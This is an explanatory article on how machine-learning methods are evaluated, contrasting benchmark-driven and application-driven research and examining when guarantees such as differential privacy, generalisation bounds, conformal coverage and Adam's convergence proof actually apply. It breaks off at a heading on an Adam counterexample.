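# How to judge whether a machine-learning method works: benchmarks, formal guarantees and real-world test data

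## Two research traditions and three kinds of evidence

Machine learning is the part of computer science that deals with programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. A machine-learning *method* is a general procedure for getting from examples to behaviour. Running a method on a particular collection of examples produces a *model*, which makes predictions about new cases, such as whether an email is spam or what crop grows in a field. To show that a new method works, researchers can compare it with its rivals on a shared set of test problems, prove a theorem about it, or try it on data from the place where people intend to use it. Researchers who design general-purpose methods tend to disagree with those who start from a practical problem about how much each kind of evidence is worth.

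### Random forests and Vision Transformers on satellite images

Remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from satellites and aircraft, is an example of this division. In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) report that a simple random forest is more effective than a Vision Transformer on many remote sensing problems. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input (is the near-infrared reading above some threshold?). Training grows each tree on a random sample of the data, and the trees then vote on the output. A Vision Transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes the sequence of patches much as a language model processes a sequence of words.

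The people who designed the Vision Transformer judged it by how accurately it classified images. After training on millions of images, it beat the best convolutional networks, the neural networks that had dominated computer vision until then, and *SatVision-TOA* (2024) cites that result as a reason to apply the design to satellite data. Mapmakers, as Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mission Critical*, usually need a prediction for every pixel of a whole region. At a resolution of ten metres, the world's land comes to nearly 1.5 trillion pixels, and some users, such as those who monitor deforestation, need new predictions more than once a week. The amount of computing a model needs is therefore among their first concerns. The European Sentinel-2 satellites also record 13 bands of light, while a photograph has three, so a model that accepts only photographs leaves ten bands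 unused. Labelled examples are scarce because often somebody has to travel to a field to see what is growing there.

Rolnick and colleagues mention the report about random forests in passing. They cite only the paper that introduced the Vision Transformer and give no measured comparison, so the claim rests on the experience of people who work with such data. One counterexample comes from Togo. The government lacked an accurate cropland map, and researchers at the University of Maryland made one in under ten days. According to *SustainBench* (2021), a neural network outperformed a random forest there.

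In *The role of spatial context and multitask learning*, Hemmerling, Schwieder and colleagues (2026) also found a random forest less accurate than a Vision Transformer at mapping crops in Bavaria. Other researchers had redesigned the transformer for satellite time series, so that it processes change over time before spatial layout. On test areas separate from the training areas, it labelled 92 to 93 percent of pixels correctly, against 80 percent for the forest. The comparison was uneven because the forest trained on only one pixel from each field. Hemmerling and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how much a pixel's surroundings help. But their smallest version, which used squares of only two by two pixels, still reached 92 percent, so the surroundings can explain little of the gap. The new architecture or the larger amount of training data probably explains more.

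Networks trained on ordinary photographs have sometimes done well. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a general-purpose model, trained on web images, that matched or beat specialised satellite models on many tasks. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025), which presents a model for global mapping, included a standard Vision Transformer as a control, and it unexpectedly outperformed the specialised systems in some cases. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (2026), only two of 13 satellite models, one of them AlphaEarth, estimated the mass of vegetation better than a conventional model that learned directly from labelled data. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) compares five pairs of models that share a design and a training objective but differ in whether they learned from satellite or generic images. The practical lesson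 is to test each candidate on the target data, because the label "pretrained on satellite imagery" does not reliably identify the better model. A general claim that random forests beat Vision Transformers, or the reverse, is too coarse to guide the choice.

### Methods-driven and application-driven research

Rolnick and colleagues use the satellite case to distinguish two ways of doing research. *Methods-driven research* designs general-purpose algorithms and judges them on standard benchmarks or by proof. *Application-driven research* starts from a real problem outside machine learning and judges a method by how well it serves that problem. Their account of methods-driven research focuses on benchmarks, but most people who prove theorems about general algorithms also want results that do not depend on any one application.

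The traditions differ first in where their tasks come from. Methods-driven researchers reuse a few well-known collections, such as ImageNet (labelled photographs), MS COCO (everyday scenes with the objects marked) and OpenAI Gym (simulated control problems and games). Papers cited these three about 26,000 times in 2023. Application-driven researchers have to define the task, usually with the doctors, ecologists or officials who have the problem. They also build benchmarks, but Rolnick and colleagues doubt that any fixed set could cover the real uses of machine learning.

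The two traditions also differ over the *metric*, the number used to score success. Labelling land cover in satellite images and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification, and a methods-driven paper would report accuracy for each. But a land-cover method also has to run over large areas on modest computers, and ecologists who feed animal identifications into their models need to know how uncertain each one is. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) makes the general point that the application determines both the relevant data and the metric. For example, when software decides whether two recordings have the same speaker, a false match may be much worse than a missed match in a forensic case, but a missed match may matter more to someone searching an archive for a voice.

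Methods-driven researchers tend to prefer large datasets and distrust small ones. Application-driven researchers often have few labelled cases and compensate with other knowledge, such as the location of each observation, extra sensor channels, or a physical law like the conservation of energy. They use that knowledge to shape the method, whereas methods-driven researchers try to keep the method as independent of the problem as possible. Proof can have a place in both traditions. Rolnick and colleagues note that in safety-critical engineering, proving anything at all may require knowledge of the particular system.

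These descriptions come from advocates of application-driven work, and the division is looser than their headings suggest. The U-Net, a network now common in image analysis, came out of biomedical imaging, and Fourier Neural Operators, first developed for the equations of fluid flow, now predict the properties of materials. The same researchers say in a plain-language summary, Mila's *AI Research Driven by Real-World Problems* (2024), that they do not want one approach to replace the other. *Position* (2026) describes benchmark work more fairly than they do. The unit of evidence in benchmark work is a gain in score together with *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one component at a time to find which of them produced the gain. Such work shows where and how well a method performs across tasks and scales, but often not why. Burden, Tešić and colleagues identify six paradigms of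 evaluation in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), so a division into two is a useful simplification.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules on which researchers compare many methods. It shows which methods scored higher under those rules, but not whether any of them is good enough for a particular purpose. The comparison also depends on the methods having run under the same rules, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers on pretrained satellite models. They found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark, apparently using the same procedure. Most results agreed closely, but in 47 cases they differed by at least five percentage points. One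 model, CROMA, scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on a benchmark of cashew plantations.

A model can memorise its training examples, so its error on them understates its error on new ones. Most benchmarks therefore score models on a *held-out test set*, which researchers use only to estimate performance, not for training or tuning. Using this score to predict performance on future cases assumes that the test cases and the future cases are all independent draws from one population. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

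Given that assumption, a theorem bounds how misleading the test set can be. Let R be the model's true error rate in the population and r its error rate on n test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that for any margin ε

Pr(|r − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With 1,000 test cases, r lies within about 4.3 percentage points of R at least 95 percent of the time, and with 10,000 cases, within about 1.4 points. This is an example of a *formal guarantee*, a theorem that a method's error, loss or information leakage stays within a stated limit if certain assumptions hold. If the assumptions don't hold in a particular case, the theorem is still true but gives no limit for that case.

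Besides the i.i.d. assumption, the inequality requires that the model was fixed before anyone looked at the test cases. The AlphaEarth researchers deliberately broke this rule by tuning their Vision Transformer control on the evaluation data, to give it every advantage, so its scores are a little inflated. The inequality also applies only to a single trained model. Training the same method again on other data would give a different model, and a claim that a *method* is better has to account for that variation. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* separates evaluating a trained model from evaluating a method because they require different handling of the data and different confidence intervals.

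The i.i.d. assumption fails under *distribution shift*, when the data a method meets in use differ systematically from the data on which people built or tested it. Scarlat, Plajer and Băicoianu (2026), in *A Modelling and Evaluation Framework for EuroCrops-Driven Sentinel-2 Crop Segmentation*, trained a neural network to mark crops in satellite images from France, Germany, Austria, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. They scored it by mean intersection over union, which divides the area where prediction and truth agree by the area that either of them covers, for each crop, and averages the results over all crops. The network reached 0.77 on held-out images from the same collection. It did clearly worse on Belgian data and on two outside benchmarks, one of them Romanian, though maize and wheat held up better than the rarer crops. Geography was only part of the shift, because some of the loss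 came from outside collections that define their crop classes or organise their images differently. Rolf and colleagues cite a starker case, in which models that detect damaged buildings lost as much as 30 percent of their accuracy at a new disaster site.

*Real-world test data* are cases that researchers collect from the setting in which people will use the method. They address distribution shift directly, because researchers can use them to estimate how well the method works in that setting. Like any sample, they have statistical limits, and a careless random split can spoil the estimate by putting similar neighbouring plots of land in both the training and test sets. Extending an estimate from Bavaria in 2020 to Togo, or to Bavaria in a drought year, also requires an argument that goes beyond the data.

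### From a complaint to a reviewing rule

In 1992 Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, complained that researchers measured percent accuracy on "the standard Irvine data sets" without regard to any larger task. These data sets, from the archive of the University of California, Irvine (UCI), were still in heavy use twenty years later, when *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings. Of these papers, 148 included experiments (97 percent, misprinted as 93 in the survey). Among the 148, 57 used synthetic data, 55 used UCI data, and 34 used no data other than these two kinds. Only one interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from.

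One year of one conference is a small sample, and the counts do not show that the methods were bad. They do show how rarely anyone asked what a result meant outside machine learning. Wagstaff attributes this to researchers seldom being experts in botany or medicine and to reviewers not asking for interpretation. The same score can also be good enough for one use and not for another. An accuracy of 80 percent might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but a person about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99 percent or more. Wagstaff offers a better example, a system for detecting oxygen deprivation in babies during birth. Its developers worked with clinicians, reported that it could have caught half of the cases early enough to intervene, with a false alarm rate of 7.5 percent, and then moved on to clinical trials. Wagstaff explicitly exempts theory and criticizes work that tests a new algorithm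 in experiments connected to neither a theorem nor a practical use.

Twelve years later, Rolnick and colleagues found that application-driven researchers still struggled with reviewers, who objected that the benchmarks were unfamiliar, the application was narrow, or the method was too simple. Some reviewers even counted a strong result against the paper, reasoning that if the method worked so well, someone would already have thought of it. In their advice to hiring committees, Rolnick and colleagues write that "tests on real-world data are generally more important than theoretical guarantees", because the guarantees often require unrealistic assumptions. They support this judgement with neither data nor a citation, and a theorist could reasonably reply that tests on real data also rest on assumptions, including that next year will resemble this year.

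The large conferences have since written the difference into their rules. In 2026, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) asked authors to choose one of five contribution types for each main-track paper: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. Reviewers fill in the same form for all five types but interpret its criteria differently. For Theory papers, NeurIPS (2026) instructs them not to penalise a lack of experiments, and to weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. In principle, a theorem can therefore pass review even if no working system satisfies its assumptions, as long as those assumptions are customary and the result is new enough.

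The use case in a Use-Inspired paper must come from needs that people outside the conference already have, and the task, methods and metrics must fit it. Reviewers should expect datasets that are not standard benchmarks. They should also expect a comparison with whatever non-machine-learning methods are in common use, which guards against weak *baselines* (the existing or simpler methods that a new method has to beat). One example that NeurIPS (2026) gave when it announced the scheme is a climate model tested on a single well-chosen dataset against both machine-learning and physics-based models. Reviewers might previously have asked for more datasets.

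ICML has gone less far than NeurIPS. Its call for papers lists application-driven machine learning as a topic, defined by the needs of end-users in areas such as healthcare and climate (ICML, 2026), but reviewers judge every main-track paper by the same criteria. ICML (2026) asks them whether proofs rest on "reasonable assumptions" and whether experiments are well designed, and lets them count application to a real use case as originality. Showing that the need is real, which NeurIPS requires of use-inspired papers, only counts in a paper's favour at ICML.

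The table follows the steps in judging a method, from choosing the task to reaching a verdict. The entries describe typical practice, and many papers combine elements from different columns.

| Step | Methods-driven research | Application-driven research |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | A standard task that other groups already use, such as classifying ImageNet photographs | A need that people outside machine learning already have, such as a national cropland map |
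| Gathering data | Large general collections, often from the internet | Often small collections from the setting of use, plus location, sensor or physical knowledge |
| Setting aside test data | Usually a random share of the collection | Whole regions, periods or groups that the model has not seen |
| Choosing the metric | Accuracy or loss, the same across datasets | Whatever the use requires, such as computing cost, stated uncertainty or the price of each kind of error |
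| Choosing the baseline | The best published machine-learning methods | Those, plus classical and non-machine-learning methods in current use |
| Using a proof | A theorem can be the whole contribution | A proof counts if the real system meets its assumptions |
| Calling it a success | A higher score with ablations, or a new theorem | The method meets the need in its setting |
| Where the verdict may fail | In a use unlike the benchmark or the assumptions | In any other setting |
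| NeurIPS 2026 type | General or Theory | Use-Inspired |

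## Checking whether a formal guarantee applies

A theorem can pass review even if no working system satisfies its assumptions, so anyone who wants to rely on a formal guarantee has to check it against their own system. Four questions cover most of the check. Is the code the algorithm that the theorem is about? Do the data meet the assumptions? Is the limit tight enough to be informative? Is the guaranteed quantity the one the user needs? These questions apply to any proof about a learning method, including proofs that a training algorithm converges. In the cases below, from private training, advertising, error bounds for neural networks and prediction sets, researchers have measured how far a working system can depart from its guarantee.

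### Is the code the algorithm in the theorem?

A trained model can leak its training data. An outsider may be able to work out, for instance, whether a certain patient's record was among the examples. *Differential privacy* is a formal limit on this leakage. Take a randomised training algorithm M and two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

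Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, a single record has no influence on the result. At ε = 1, it can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ, which is often 0.00001. At ε = 8, the factor is about 3,000.

The usual way to train a neural network under this limit is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training changes the model in many small steps, each calculated from a small batch of examples. Each example contributes a gradient, the direction of change that would most reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, adds up the gradients in the batch, then adds random noise with standard deviation σC. Shortening the gradients limits how much one person can contribute, and the noise hides most of that contribution.

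The value of ε also depends on how the program draws its batches. Under *Poisson subsampling*, the program includes each example in each batch with a fixed probability, independently of everything else. An observer cannot know which batches contain a given person, and this uncertainty lowers ε for the same amount of noise. Most training software instead *shuffles* the examples into random order and cuts the list into equal batches, so each example appears exactly once in every pass through the data. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) explains that Poisson batches vary in size, which suits neither compilers nor chips, and that drawing them is slow when the data do not fit in memory. Shuffled batches depend on one another, which makes the privacy proof hard. Many developers therefore shuffle the data and report the ε that the theorem gives for Poisson subsampling.

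Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, tested such reports with an *audit*, which is a guessing game. A challenger trains on D or D′, chosen at random, and an adversary looks at the output and guesses whether the record was present. Many rounds give a false positive rate α and a false negative rate β. Applying the definition to the outputs on which the adversary guesses "present" gives 1 − β ≤ e^ε α + δ, and therefore

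ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ)/α).

Suppose the adversary detects the record in half of the runs that contain it and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the others. Then ε is at least ln(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3, so a claim of ε = 1 must be wrong. To allow for chance, auditors use upper confidence limits for the error rates α and β in the formula, which gives a lower limit on leakage. An audit can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm one, because a low figure may only mean that the adversary was weak.

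Annamalai and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 10,000 pictures of T-shirts and trousers in batches of 100. The Poisson calculation gave ε = 1.0, but their audit gave a lower bound of 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the lower bound was only 0.96. They also audited 101 combinations of noise, batch count and training length from two earlier papers on private image classifiers and language models. One paper stated that it combined shuffling with Poisson figures, and they found shuffling in the other by reading its code. About two thirds of the combinations leaked substantially more than the theorem for Poisson subsampling allows. The largest ratio of audited to reported ε was 4.25, for a language model with a reported ε of 3.00 and an audited ε of 12.73. For one image classifier, the reported and audited values nearly agreed, at 6.24 and 6.39.

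Mistakes in the shuffling increased the leakage further. If the program cuts the data into batches first and shuffles only the order of the batches, a setting with a calculated ε of 0.1 has a true ε of at least 1.00. Shuffling within a buffer of 1,000 examples, a tenth of the dataset, gave 0.29. Annamalai and colleagues found the batch-first order in 290 public code files, against about 10,800 with the correct order. Those files were for ordinary, non-private training, so they show that the mistake is easy to make but not that any private system contains it.

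The adversaries in these audits were strong. The adversary that produced the figure of 3.46 could insert a gradient of its own into every batch, and the audits of the 101 combinations replaced the network with a simple sum and let the adversary control all the inputs. An adversary who could insert only the target's gradient never found more leakage than the Poisson figure. The audits are therefore weak evidence about the danger to an actual person, but good evidence that the reported numbers were wrong, because ε is by definition a limit that holds against the strongest adversary.

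Developers can repair the mismatch by changing the code to fit the theorem. Chua and colleagues did this by capping the size of Poisson batches, padding the smaller ones with zero-weight dummy examples, and adjusting the proof to allow for the cap. At equal noise, their models performed about as well as models trained on shuffled batches. Developers can also use a new sampling scheme with its own proof. *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) analyses one in which each example takes part in exactly k of the T training steps, chosen at random. Under Poisson subsampling, the number of appearances varies by chance, and a person who happens to appear unusually often is easier to detect. Across more than 60 realistic settings, the fixed count needed up to 9.6 percent less noise for the same ε. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) extends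 the accounting for this kind of scheme to training methods whose noise is correlated from step to step.

Most implementations still shuffle the data but report privacy figures calculated for Poisson subsampling, according to Ertan and van Dijk (2026) in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*. They also prove that making the code match the theorem does not remove the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. For one pass through shuffled data in M steps, either the noise multiplier σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or some adversary does much better than chance. With 1,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.27. Below it, an adversary can get its false positive and false negative rates to add up to about 55 percent or less, compared with 100 percent for blind guessing. Poisson subsampling has the same limit up to a constant factor, and in their experiments noise at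 the threshold already reduced accuracy substantially.

Code that does use Poisson subsampling can still differ from the algorithm in the proof. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual proof treats the noisy sum of gradients as the output of each step, whereas most programs first divide that sum by the expected or actual batch size. The division also shrinks the noise, by a slightly different factor for a dataset of N people than for one of N + 1. If the model has a million parameters, an adversary gets a million noisy numbers to use in estimating the scale of the noise and so telling the two datasets apart.

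Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published methods, and all four leaked more than their stated guarantee. The audit takes a lot of computation, so their datasets had only four and five records, and they chose a noise level that makes the gap easy to see. They calculated that with 60,000 records, three of the methods would still have noticeably weaker privacy than claimed, while the fourth might be close to its claim. Comparing code with a theorem also requires comparing their definitions, because much depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Annamalai and colleagues, for example, replace the missing record with a blank, which keeps both datasets the same size. Dividing by the expected batch size should then reveal nothing, because the divisor is the same for both.

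For DP-SGD, real leakage seems unlikely to be much lower than the proved limit. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that the best audits come within about 30 percent of that limit under several kinds of adversary. When they added a filter that removes suspicious examples during training, the audited leakage fell close to zero but the proved limit did not change. They caution that the low figure is not a formal guarantee, since a better audit may raise it.

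### Do the data meet the assumptions?

In the privacy case, a developer can find the mismatch by reading the code, but assumptions about data can be harder to check. Suppose an advertiser wants to know how many purchases an ad caused. The best method is an experiment that withholds the ad from a randomly chosen control group. Many advertisers have no such group, so analysts compare people who saw the ad with people who did not and adjust for the recorded differences.

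Econometricians have proved that some of these adjustments, including *double machine learning*, recover the true effect from large samples under certain conditions. The critical condition is *unconfoundedness*, which means that among people with the same recorded features, whether someone saw the advertisement is unrelated to how likely they were to buy with or without it. A hidden factor that affects both exposure and buying, such as being about to shop online, violates this condition. Nobody can test for such a factor with the observational data alone, because the data don't record it.

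Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, could test it because they had experiments to compare with. They analysed 663 comparisons between a test group and a randomly chosen control group at Facebook, which ran between November 2019 and March 2020 and measured 1,673 outcomes in total. The median comparison had more than seven million users. They then set the control groups aside, as if the advertisers had never had them. Within each test group, they used data on the users who had seen the advertisement and those who had not to estimate its effect.

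They tried two methods with more than 5,000 recorded features per user. *Propensity score matching* predicts each user's probability of seeing the advertisement, sorts users into 100 bands by that probability, and compares exposed with unexposed users inside each band. Double machine learning adds a second model that predicts the outcome, and combines the two models so that errors in either affect the estimate less. It applies each model only to users outside that model's training data. The table gives the median *lift*, the percentage by which the advertisement raised the rate of an action among those who saw it.

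| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching | Median error of double machine learning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 |

The errors in the last column come from comparing the estimates one outcome at a time, so they are larger than the gaps between the medians. In about three quarters of the 1,673 cases, the double machine learning estimate differed from the experimental one by more than chance would explain. It still came closer to the truth than a raw comparison of exposed and unexposed users in roughly four cases out of five. Both methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who already knew the advertiser, but the errors were large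 even for new customers.

The failure does not refute the theorem. Facebook decides who sees an advertisement through a rapid series of auctions, using predictions that it updates continually and mostly does not store. Gordon and colleagues think the missing auction data explain the failure better than any weakness in the models, though the comparison alone cannot show whether an unrecorded factor or a poorly fitted model caused it. Advertisers usually have far fewer features than Facebook, so they have less reason to believe the assumption holds for them.

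The same three researchers have since developed a method that relies on a different assumption, that new campaigns are like those already tested in experiments. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) used 2,226 experiments at Meta, Facebook's parent company, to train a model that predicts a campaign's effect from its overall characteristics. On campaigns outside its training data, the model explained 88 percent of the variation in extra sales or other actions per dollar, against 19 percent for the industry's usual rule, which credits an action to the last advertisement clicked in the previous seven days. The advantage was much smaller for decisions, which differed from those based on the experiment in 8 to 12 percent of campaigns with the model and 12 to 20 percent with the usual rule. The new assumption is also uncertain,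 since advertisers who run experiments may differ from those who don't, but an advertiser can check it by running a few more experiments.

### Is the limit tight enough to say anything?

A theorem can describe the right algorithm, have all its assumptions met, and still be useless because the limit it proves is trivially true. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses the standard term *vacuous* for such a limit, for example that a classifier's error rate is at most 150 percent.

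Vacuous limits are common among *generalisation bounds*, which limit a model's error on new cases using its error on the training data. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to training error, because training picks the model that suits the data. The simplest remedy is to apply the inequality to every model that training could have produced and add up the chances of being misled. If there are K possible models and n training cases, then with 95 percent confidence the true error R and the training error r satisfy

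R ≤ r + √((ln K + ln 20)/(2n)).

The formula works well when K is small. In an example from *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), the best of 100 classifiers gets 26 percent of 1,000 cases wrong, and the formula puts its true error below about 32 percent. For a neural network with 100,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, K is 2 to the power of 3.2 million. With 60,000 training cases, the square root then comes to about 4.3, an allowance of 430 percentage points. Reducing that to ten points would take about 110 million cases, and a network with 100,000 parameters is tiny by current standards.

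If a network is tested on 10,000 cases that played no part in its training, K is 1 and the margin is the 1.4 percentage points already given for a test of that size, however many parameters the network has. A held-out test therefore comes with a formal guarantee, although people tend to think of it as an experiment. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) likewise treats the test-set bound as one way to certify a model, alongside bounds that come from training data.

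The most successful way to get informative limits on error from training data alone is the *PAC-Bayes* bound. Instead of counting possible models, it measures the difference between two probability distributions over networks, one that the researcher chooses before seeing the data and one chosen afterwards. The penalty grows with this difference, so it can stay small in a huge network if training settles on a region where small changes to the weights barely affect performance. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to get the first non-vacuous bounds for practical neural networks.

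The best recent results are informative but still loose. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports an error bound that does not grow with the number of parameters. The bound is 8.8 to 9.4 percent for several deep image classifiers, whereas older bounds of this type exceed 100 percent at about 100,000 parameters. The classifiers' error on 10,000 unseen images was 0.8 to 1.0 percent. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to that test gives an upper bound of about 2.4 percent, roughly a quarter of the paper's bound. An exact binomial calculation, which is tighter when errors are rare, would lower it to about 1.2 percent.

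For language models the margin is smaller. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper limit on the average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), measured in bits. For GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, the limit is 14.84 bits, while random guessing from its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives an error of 15.62 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the model does at least as well as a random pick from about 29,000 tokens. For Gemma-2B, a larger model from Google, the limit is 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for random guessing. Both results used 200,000 calibration samples, and with 32,000 the limit for GPT-2 became vacuous. These limits are too loose to help in choosing a language model, but they are progress for a theory that long gave no useful guarantees for such models.

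Bounds computed from training data are most useful when labelled cases are scarce. With only 100 held-out cases, Hoeffding's margin widens to almost 14 points, and those cases can't be used for training. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) presents PAC-Bayes bounds as attractive because the same data can be used for both learning and certification. The certificate usually covers a network that draws its weights at random from the second distribution, so a developer who deploys a single fixed network would need a further argument. Neither kind of bound applies if the new cases come from a different population.

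### Is the guaranteed quantity the one you need?

*Conformal prediction* turns the output of any model into a set of possible answers, such as three diagnoses instead of one. Its guarantee concerns *coverage*, the probability that the set contains the true answer. The guarantee is tight and rests on modest assumptions, but users can still easily misread it.

To get 90 percent coverage, the user collects labelled cases that played no part in training, called calibration cases, and scores each by how badly the model did on it. A common score is one minus the probability the model assigned to the true answer. With 999 calibration cases, the user takes the 900th smallest score as a threshold. The prediction set for a new case contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

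The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and the new case would have been equally likely in any other order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new case's score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance that it falls within the first 900 is at least 90 percent. The argument also works for a poor model, but the sets will be larger.

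This 90 percent is an average over all cases. Suppose that 80 percent of a hospital's patients are adults, with coverage of 95 percent, and the rest are children, with coverage of 70 percent. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent, as the theorem requires, but the sets for children miss the right diagnosis 30 percent of the time. A doctor would therefore be wrong to assume that a child's set has a 90 percent chance of containing the right diagnosis. The hospital can calibrate separately for children if it knows in advance that the distinction matters and has enough labelled cases. The 90 percent is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 100 calibration cases, the coverage that a particular threshold achieves is typically within about three points of 90.

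When coverage differs between groups, overall coverage also depends on the mix of patients. If the share of children rises from a fifth to a half, overall coverage falls to 82.5 percent, even though the model and the patients in each group are the same as before. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general problem, in which coverage falls below the target as the share of hard cases grows and rises above it as the share of easy cases grows.

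Other shifts can do far more damage. *KMM-CP* (2026) measures their effect on models that predict the properties of molecules. It sets coverage targets between 50 and 90 percent and reports the average gap between target and actual coverage. When the molecules were divided at random, the gap was 0.4 percentage points on a dataset about HIV and 3.5 on one about whether a substance passes from the blood into the brain. When they were divided by chemical structure, so that the test molecules were unlike the calibration ones, the gaps rose to 18 and 46 points. Because the average target was 70 percent, covering too often could produce an average gap of at most 30 points, so many of the sets behind the 46-point gap must have contained the truth much less often than the target. The structural split is a deliberately hard test, but chemists looking for new drugs are usually interested in molecules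 unlike the known ones. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, compares the old and new scores directly. In the tasks where the method failed catastrophically, the statistical distance between them was 0.68 to 0.96, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

Researchers have responded with methods that adapt the threshold. One family weights the calibration cases. If a certain kind of molecule is three times as common in the new data as in the calibration data, each calibration molecule of that kind counts three times. *KMM-CP* estimates these weights by statistically matching the calibration data to the new data. Weighting requires that the relation between a molecule's structure and its properties stays the same, and it cannot help with kinds of molecule that are missing from the calibration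 data. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) instead puts an upper limit on the coverage lost to a shift by measuring how far the distribution of scores has moved, and needs only unlabelled cases from the new setting.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) also uses unlabelled new cases, with the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. It proves a lower limit on coverage that depends on how accurate the model was on the original data and how large the shift is. In experiments on standard image benchmarks, the method recovered part of the lost coverage but produced larger prediction sets. Coverage is hard to judge without the average set size, because a set that lists every possible answer has perfect coverage but is useless.

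## Choosing between a method with a proof and one without

Even when a guarantee applies to the system, a rival method with no guarantee may work better. Adam, the most popular algorithm for training neural networks, is a well-known example. The paper that introduced it included a convergence proof that turned out to be wrong. Researchers later proved that Adam can fail on simple problems and proposed a replacement that provably does not, but most people kept using Adam.

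### Adam and its convergence proof

Ordinary training moves each parameter of a network a small step against its gradient. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, also adjusts the size of the step for each parameter separately. For a parameter x with gradient g_t at step t, it keeps two running averages and then updates x:

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

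x_{t+1} = x_t − η_t · m_t / √v_t

Here m averages recent gradients, v averages their squares, and η_t is the step size. β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and control how slowly older gradients lose weight in the averages. Kingma and Ba recommend β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The full algorithm also adds a tiny constant to the denominator and corrects both averages for starting at zero. If every gradient of a parameter were 100 times larger, dividing by √v would keep its steps the same, so one step size can serve parameters whose gradients differ greatly in size.

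Kingma and Ba analysed Adam by its *regret*. At each step the algorithm picks a value x_t and then learns the loss function f_t, which could be the error on the next batch of training examples. After T steps, the regret is

R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min_x Σ f_t(x),

the total loss minus the loss of the best single x chosen in hindsight. The *average regret* is R_T/T. If it shrinks to zero, the algorithm does as well in the long run as that best fixed choice. Kingma and Ba's theorem covers convex losses, whose graphs are bowls or straight lines with no separate valleys. For such losses, with limited gradients and a gradually shrinking step size, it states that Adam's average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The losses of neural networks are not convex. Kingma and Ba acknowledged this and relied on experiments there, so even a correct proof would not have covered Adam's main use.

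The proof bounds the regret of each step by the drop in the squared distance between x_t and the best point, multiplied by a weight √v_t/η_t, plus a smaller term. If the weights never fall, these bounds add up to a small total. They never fall in plain gradient descent, which has no v and whose step size only shrinks. In Adam, v falls whenever recent gradients are smaller than older ones, and the weight can fall with it. Kingma and Ba had assumed that it could not. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) found the mistake and built problems on which Adam fails in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, first presented in 2018.

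### A counterexample with three slopes

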